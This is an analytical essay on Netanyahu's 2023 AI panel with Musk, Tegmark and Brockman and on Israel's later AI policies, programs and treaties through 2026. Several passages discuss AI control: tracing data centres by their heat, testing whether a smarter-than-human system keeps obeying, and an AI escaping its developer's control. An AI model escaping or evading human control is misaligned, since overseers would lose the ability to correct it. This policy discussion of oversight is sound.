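Netanyahu called the third tier the most difficult. He told Musk that "bad actors" was a laundered term for rogue states, crime syndicates, runaway corporations and even runaway individuals, like the James Bond villain on his island. Such a villain would need computing power, large amounts of data, algorithms and very able people. Netanyahu asked whether anyone could trace these things and so "police the planet against the little guys".

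Musk said yes, for superintelligence. It sits in huge data centres, some with hundreds of thousands of computers, and not inside a robot as in films. A computer turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes, also gives off about 100 megawatts of heat. An infrared camera in space would detect that. Musk said such a place would be hard to hide, except perhaps at the bottom of the ocean.

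Netanyahu compared this with his experience of nuclear weapons. A bomb needs nuclear scientists, who can fit in a small room, and enriched uranium, which is made in plants that other countries can trace fairly well. If powerful AI also depends on something large and visible, only a few actors can build it. He called this good news because it allowed some hope of control.

The comparison works best for training the largest new models. Like Musk, Hendrycks and Khoja observe that leading data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. MIRI would also place the red lines at this stage, at chip factories and large concentrations of compute, because other governments can see them.

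Heat shows that a building uses a lot of power, but not what its computers are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. Analysts could just as easily miss real progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its leading American counterparts, partly because of better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. R1 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations.

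The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese labs could still use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states verify where chips are and inspect data centres with the help of AI. The inspections would matter more, because a government can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it.

The comparison with uranium fails altogether once a model exists. Every new bomb needs more enriched uranium, while a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would take up 70 gigabytes if each parameter were stored in one byte. That fits on a memory stick, and a single server can run the model, although training it may have taken thousands of chips. DeepSeek published R1 as an open-weight model, so anyone could download its parameters, and according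 to AI Frontiers, leading Chinese firms increasingly release their models openly. A commenter on Trazzi's post about the panel raised this objection in 2023, arguing that AI spreads much more easily than nuclear weapons and that the threat of mutual destruction can't dissuade everyone who will have it.

Musk answered a narrower question than Netanyahu had asked. He said that AI ranges from programs that manage a calendar to minds beyond human understanding, and he promised visibility only for the most advanced systems, but a crime syndicate could hack a hospital without a superintelligence. If a dangerous ability first appears in a few enormous data centres, tracing can give governments time to prepare their defences before somebody copies or cheaply reproduces it. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China was probably only months behind the United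 States, so that period may be short.

### The pause and the regulator

Netanyahu's plan assumed that companies would keep building more powerful AI. On the panel, according to Rev's second transcript, Tegmark, who had signed the pause letter, said that they should pause the riskiest work. He suggested copying the rules for medicines. A company has to run a clinical trial and persuade experts that a new drug is safe before selling it, and Tegmark wanted developers of very powerful AI to meet the same burden of proof before release.

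Netanyahu asked whether regulators or legislators would set the standards. Tegmark replied that Israeli scientists, not members of the Knesset, decide whether to approve a drug, with the government involved. His reply identifies who should judge AI systems but not how they should do it. A drug trial counts recoveries and side effects, but nobody has an equally reliable way to test whether a system more capable than its testers will keep obeying them. Approval before release would also come too late if a model were already dangerous during training or while its developer was using it internally. The pause letter, which was about training, would have covered that case.

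Musk wanted a regulatory agency that would start with a team to study the technology, then propose rules, and only later impose them. He compared it to the agencies that oversee food, drugs and aircraft, and to referees in sports. He admitted that regulation slows things down and that companies sometimes capture their regulators, but he thought the public would not want to do without most regulatory agencies.

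Brockman objected to the pause partly because he thought it missed what the labs were doing. He took the letter's main demand to be that nobody train GPT-5 for six months, and OpenAI had not planned to train it in that time anyway. He also argued that safety and commercial success mostly require the same things, because customers hate a model that makes things up. OpenAI had predicted very accurately how good GPT-4 would be before training it, and if such a prediction had looked unreliable, its engineers would have stopped to find out why. MIRI is less confident about prediction, and objects that developers have not been able to tell in advance how good their next model will be at a particular task, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Both can be right, because a forecast of overall performance can be accurate and still miss the one ability that matters for safety.

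Tegmark said he had never expected the letter to cause an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to discuss the issue. He pointed out that OpenAI's leaders had said they might one day want to stop. He said he would trust a promise from Musk to slow down his Tesla more if the car had brakes. He asked Brockman what would make OpenAI pause, and how it would then resist the commercial pressure to continue.

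Brockman did not name a criterion. He said that the future would not be as simple as seeing something odd and sending everyone home, and that he wanted "maximum velocity efforts towards a good future". But he described one case in which the market works against safety. OpenAI at first recorded how customers used its models so that it could investigate anything suspicious. Companies wanted their data deleted at once, and OpenAI had to agree to win their business, which left it with nothing to investigate. He said that a rule binding every developer would prevent a race to the bottom. This is a good argument for Musk's regulator, and it came from the panellist who was least worried about the pace of development.

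Netanyahu had already said of the pause, "It's not going to happen." He said nobody could put the genie back into the bottle, and he wasn't sure anyone could even slow AI down. His prediction has held up well, since no general pause has followed, but it is weaker as an argument because governments help decide whether a pause happens, and he was the only head of government on the stage.

### Proofs of safety

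Tegmark's most technical proposal was to make AI systems prove that they are safe. He gave Netanyahu a paper he had co-written on the idea. People cannot follow everything a much cleverer machine does, but they can demand a mathematical proof that it will stay within certain limits, and even the cleverest machine cannot do what is provably impossible. People would only have to check the proof, because the machine would have to find it.

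Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. For example, someone trying to show that 8,633 is not prime could divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and would fail 23 times before reaching 89. But anyone who is told that 89 times 97 is 8,633 can confirm it with one multiplication, without having to trust the person who found the numbers. A computer checks a long proof in much the same way, by testing whether each line follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. Tegmark said that a 300-line program, short enough for people to understand, can do this for any proof.

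Netanyahu asked how one could know that a proof was beyond dispute, and whether somebody might discover "alien mathematics". Tegmark replied that the famous limits on mathematical proof concern infinities, while every computer is finite. Brockman saw a more practical difficulty in making the mathematical description of the machine match the real one. He still thought that proofs might let defenders permanently stop many kinds of hacking. If so, there would be fewer ways to attack, which would also make mutually assured chaos less likely.

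In 2023, Tegmark said, the field was still in its Stone Age because humans wrote most of the proofs. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs for the proof checker Lean. By 2026, AI systems were also writing checkable proofs of new research results. AI can now do much of the work of finding proofs, which had sounded like the most speculative part of Tegmark's plan.

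The harder part is deciding what to prove. An Olympiad problem comes with a precise statement, which people translated into Lean for AlphaProof. Engineers can also state precisely that no outsider can read a certain file. Nobody has defined as precisely what it means for an AI system not to harm or manipulate people, and a valid proof of the wrong statement would give false comfort. Large language models are harder still, because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no programmer wrote and that are much harder to reason about than ordinary code. For now, machine-written proofs are most useful for securing the software around an AI system.

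### Acceleration and cooperation

After dismissing the pause, Netanyahu said that the only thing to do was to "accelerate our own efforts". Four days later, at the UN, he called for quick joint action on the dangers. The two statements are compatible if those efforts included safety and regulation, and his next remarks in Fremont were about setting standards quickly. But he had just said that nobody could slow AI down, so he most likely meant development as well. He has favoured faster development since then. JNS later quoted him as saying that leadership in AI would be "decisive in continuing to strengthen our power".

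A country can develop AI quickly and still cooperate on its dangers. Mazarr recommends something like this for the United States, but he pairs investment with formal promises not to attack a rival's AI programme and with openness about American intentions. Netanyahu offered rivals no such assurance. Without one, each side is likely to speed up when the other does, and agreement gets harder as either side nears a decisive lead.

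Acceleration also conflicts with his account of the problem. About six minutes before he rejected the pause, he had said that social and political development was lagging behind the technology, and compared the situation to having nuclear technology in the Stone Age. If institutions are that far behind, faster development leaves them less time to catch up. The order of his plan also adds delay. He proposed "First like-minded states, then the world", and invited the panel to Israel to continue the discussion with a few other leaders. He set no date for either stage, although he thought humanity might have only a few years to adapt.

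## What his government did about AI afterwards

On the Fremont panel, Netanyahu said he would announce a national AI policy "in a few months". The day after the livestream, *Netanyahu meets Musk was pure public relations*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, described two men with image problems who had interviewed each other amusingly but to little effect. Netanyahu had cited investment by Musk in Israel as one reason for the meeting, but neither man mentioned it on air.

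In Fremont, Netanyahu wanted both rules to limit the risks of AI and programs to give a country more of it. His government has since produced a set of non-binding principles and, after long delays, a program to build capacity. These later events cannot reveal his motives.

### The policy principles of December 2023

Israel's first policy on AI regulation and ethics appeared within a few months. The innovation minister, Ofir Akunis, endorsed it on 13 December 2023, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But officials had published a draft for comment in November 2022, before Netanyahu returned to office, so what he heard in Fremont probably had little influence on it.

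*Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an English summary from the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, lists seven problems: discrimination, lack of human oversight, decisions that nobody can explain, people not knowing that they are dealing with an AI, safety, legal liability and privacy. The ministry preferred to let existing regulators, such as those for medicine, cars, banking and insurance, decide whether their own fields needed new rules, rather than have one broad AI law. Regulators would fit any rules to the size of the risk and use "soft" tools where they could, such as voluntary standards and supervised trials. The ministry also recommended non-binding ethical principles based on those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A new coordination centre would advise the regulators and represent Israel abroad.

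This approach is sensible for harm inside one industry. A banking regulator knows what an unfair loan decision looks like, and a country that sells most of its software abroad gains from having rules that match the ones its customers follow. The approach works less well for the dangers Netanyahu described at the UN. If a general-purpose AI system escaped its developer's control, no banking or medical regulator would be responsible for it.

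The ministry's summary does not mention loss of control. Its passage on human oversight is about unnoticed errors, and says that requiring a human in the loop is not always possible or even desirable, because much of the value of AI comes from automation. The ministry expected developers to have good reasons of their own to reduce safety risks, much as Brockman had argued on the panel, but allowed that regulators might sometimes have to step in. It left frontier AI, the most capable general models, to future work. The policy covers only the private sector, so it does not apply to the army's targeting systems.

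The paper's standing is also weak. A minister adopted it, but the government as a whole had not approved it by March 2024, when the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, finished examining the matter. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Comptroller told the ministries to update the principles, bring them to the government and consider whether Israel needed legislation like the European Union's. The Israel Innovation Authority (2025) kept the earlier approach in its paper on the national program, calling for regulation that encourages "responsible innovation" and stays compatible with international standards.

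### International commitments

Israel came closer to Netanyahu's warnings when it joined the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, at the British summit that Dowden had announced at the UN. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or unintended. They also mentioned problems of control and promised to study the risks together. The declaration has no legal force, and its signatories were not all like-minded states, since China also joined.

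The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, wrote the only binding treaty on the list. Israel signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Wrobel's *Israel signs global treaty to address risks of artificial intelligence* described it as a legal framework against harmful and discriminatory outcomes of AI. Signing is only a step towards joining, and the treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the organisation, have ratified it (Council of Europe, 2024). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026, so the treaty does not yet bind anyone.

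Even if it were in force, the treaty would do little about the dangers that worried Netanyahu most. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but not national defence. It also lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, which build nearly all the leading models. Norway and the European Union have declared that they will apply its obligations to companies, but the database shows no declaration from Israel.

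Pax Silica looks more like the group Netanyahu had in mind. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to reduce its allies' dependence on China. Israel was one of the first seven signatories, with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. The declaration they signed is non-binding, according to MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry.

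In Fremont, Netanyahu had said that like-minded states would first decide which technologies not to share, then agree on a common set of ethical standards and regulations. The declaration, printed in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, includes something like the first step but not the second. The signatories see a need to coordinate how they keep sensitive technologies away from "countries or entities of concern". They call trustworthy AI essential to their security but set no limits on what anyone may build.

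The group has also become less like-minded as it has grown. Qatar joined in January 2026 despite its hostile relations with Israel. Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, presented this as a success, telling Jewish Insider that the two countries had agreed that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies". Netanyahu had wanted to begin with shared values. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that some critics find the group unfocused and too centred on the United States, and ask why it leaves out Canada.

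Israel and the United States also formed a partnership of their own on 16 January 2026. In the *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026), the two governments planned to research AI, chips, robotics, space and energy together and to protect sensitive technology better. They said the statement creates no legal obligations and commits neither side to spend anything.

By the middle of 2026, the American-led group was moving away from regulation. At its June summit, 35 countries signed a statement promising "pro-innovation regulation" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*). Helberg said that governments should not see AI mainly "through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). He added that his government saw the danger as threats to critical infrastructure and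 cyber security. The statement is separate from the declaration, and membership of Pax Silica does not by itself make Israel a signatory. But Israel's closest partner in AI now wants to avoid restriction, which makes a code of conduct among like-minded states less likely than it was in 2023.

### Money approved and not spent

Netanyahu's June 2023 pledge of a national AI strategy was at least his second. In 2018, according to the State Comptroller, he ordered work on a national plan to put Israel among the world's top five countries in core technologies, including AI. Hundreds of experts worked on it as volunteers for about two years and presented a draft to him in May 2019. The final report, published in September 2020, proposed a budget of 10 billion shekels, but the government never discussed it.

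A smaller plan did slightly better. An expert committee chaired by Orna Berry recommended a program in December 2020, and governments approved about a fifth of the money it asked for, in two phases. The phase for 2021 to 2023 had NIS 550 million, and by its end officials had signed agreements worth NIS 220 million, or 40%. They did worst on high-performance computing, where they used NIS 30 million of 270 million, or 11%. They awarded about 50 scholarships, although the committee had recommended roughly 1,000. Between 2019 and 2024 Israel fell from fifth to ninth place in the Tortoise index, an international AI ranking, and in 2024 it ranked 32nd for government strategy.

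Netanyahu shares the blame for that phase with his rivals Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid, who led the government for more than half of it. His own government approved NIS 500 million for the next phase in February 2023, to be spent from 2023 to 2026, but the agencies involved didn't sign their agreement until September 2024. The Israel Innovation Authority then announced that the phase would run until 2027.

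The war that began on 7 October 2023, nineteen days after the panel, explains some of this. The defence ministry's research directorate was responsible for the computers needed to train large models, and it plainly had other priorities that autumn. But the auditors found that the innovation ministry had stopped leading national AI policy after the change of government in January 2023, nine months before the war. They blamed the lack of any body with overall responsibility and did not blame the war. They also recommended that the prime minister, who had started the effort in 2018, supervise it through his National Security Council.

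### The directorate and the 2026 program

Netanyahu moved responsibility for AI into his own office. He asked Jacob Nagel, a professor and reserve brigadier general, for a strategic plan. In the summer of 2025, Nagel's committee recommended spending NIS 25 billion over five years, about $7 billion at the time, and creating a new body to run the effort. Port2Port's *National AI Hub Launched by Israeli Government* reported a decision to create such a unit in the Prime Minister's Office, with NIS 120 million for 2025 and 2026. The government was to approve a multi-year plan within 120 days.

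The Prime Minister's Office announced the National AI Directorate on 12 October 2025, according to J-Wire's *Israel launches new AI strategy* (2026). Its head is Erez Askal, who used to command the army's visual intelligence unit. Askal and the transport minister joined Netanyahu's December 2025 call with Musk. The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported that they also discussed legislation on self-driving cars and Israel's cooperation with Tesla. Musk agreed to attend a transport conference in Israel the following March. These plans were closer to the business that Globes had found missing in 2023, but they were still not an investment.

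The government approved a preliminary work plan for the directorate in May 2026 and the national program on 16 June, well after the 120 days had run out and 33 months after the panel. There was also a war with Iran that year. Netanyahu launched the program at a ceremony on 9 August, with an election approaching, and Askal presented the details three days later.

Assaf Gilead of Globes compared the result with Nagel's plan in an article that The Jerusalem Post republished as *From supercomputers to quantum tech, Israel's AI strategy remains fragmented*. He found it "extremely modest" and without an itemised budget. The main differences are these:

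| | Nagel's plan, 2025 | Program presented in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | NIS 25 billion over five years | No itemised budget |
| Computing | NIS 18 billion for a supercomputer with 60,000 Nvidia chips within two years | An intention to buy up to 100,000 Nvidia processors within a few years, at an undisclosed cost |
| Researchers | NIS 2 billion to bring talent back and develop it | 100 scientists to return; three had agreed so far |
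| Training | NIS 1 billion for high schools and the army | 30 hours of AI lessons a year in the 8th and 9th grades |

The program also includes a tender for a quantum computer, again with no known budget, and a declared intention to found a "physical AI city" with a hospital and a school. A national institute with tens of millions of shekels in funding will coordinate projects with private companies. Gilead, in the Hebrew original, *חזון ה-AI של ישראל* (2026), counts this as the fourth national AI program and complains that it pushes aside the hardest questions: supercomputing, an independent language model and the shortage of electricity. The investor Lior Prosor was milder two months earlier in *Israel's first AI prime minister* (2026), calling the directorate and Pax Silica "small positive steps" that did not yet amount to a national doctrine.

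The program addresses some of the dangers Netanyahu listed in 2023. The government resolution creates a mechanism for long-term policy on the labour market, according to Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026). This could matter a great deal, since The Jerusalem Post's *Israel attempts to catch up in AI* put the number of people preparing to change jobs at four million, most of the country's workforce. JNS's *Israel approves national AI plan to become technology powerhouse* reports that the plan also includes stronger defences against deepfakes, which relate to his fear of manipulated minds, and work on AI for cyber security. Neither report on the program's approval mentions research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

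Askal argues for the program by saying that the coming years will decide which countries lead in AI and which must rely on what others have built. That month, the US Department of Commerce made the American company Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its latest models, The National reported. Israelis were not exempt, even though Israel belongs to Pax Silica. A country that runs its hospitals or army on such a model therefore has reason to want an alternative.

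Buying 100,000 processors from an American company provides only part of an independent AI capability. Israel would still depend on Washington for the chips and need a model to run on them. Bennett, who also wants Israel to be strong at every level of AI, conceded in The Jerusalem Post's *Naftali Bennett* that the country had probably missed its chance to build frontier models from scratch. Downloadable open-weight models are therefore the most likely way for Israel to use the processors independently.

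Gilead is right that it is hard to hold anyone to a program without a budget, but the earlier programs had budgets and the money went unspent. The Comptroller found that no single body was responsible for the whole effort. The directorate can be that body if the next government keeps and funds it. It has at least continued since the election. In November 2026 Askal launched the national institute, which will work on nine challenges, including health care, education and the ageing population, and aims to complete five missions within a year, according to i24NEWS's *Israel's AI chief* (2026).

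### His language at the launch

At the August ceremony, Netanyahu said that AI would change the lives of everyone in Israel and of generations to come. The two goals he named were to make Israel a "global superpower" in AI and to promote its economic success. He also warned that those who failed to keep up would be "left behind", as The Jerusalem Post's *Israel launches national AI program, Benjamin Netanyahu vows to become global superpower* reported.

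At the launch, he reused some ideas from his 2023 UN speech for a different purpose. In that speech, he had contrasted AI with the industrial revolution, which gave people far longer to adapt, and had argued that the little time available called for joint action on AI's dangers. This time he compared the two as changes of similar size and used the lack of time as a reason for Israel to hurry, speaking of a "historic window of opportunity" that was "a very short one", according to Israel National News' *Netanyahu launches national AI program* (2026).

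He may still have been worried about AI when he launched the program. Leaders rarely talk about catastrophe when they launch an industrial program, especially before an election, and in a single week of 2023 he had promised both to accelerate Israel's AI efforts and to confront the dangers. The launch does show that he thought the first promise would appeal more to Israeli voters. His party also announced that Oren Dobronsky, an entrepreneur known from the Israeli version of *Shark Tank*, would be responsible for AI in the next government.

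Askal still talks about control, meaning control by other people. In November he warned that Israel could lose its sovereignty to foreign companies unless it developed its own AI and data centres, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*. Domestic data centres would give Israel more say over who may use a model, but would not make the model more likely to follow its users' instructions.
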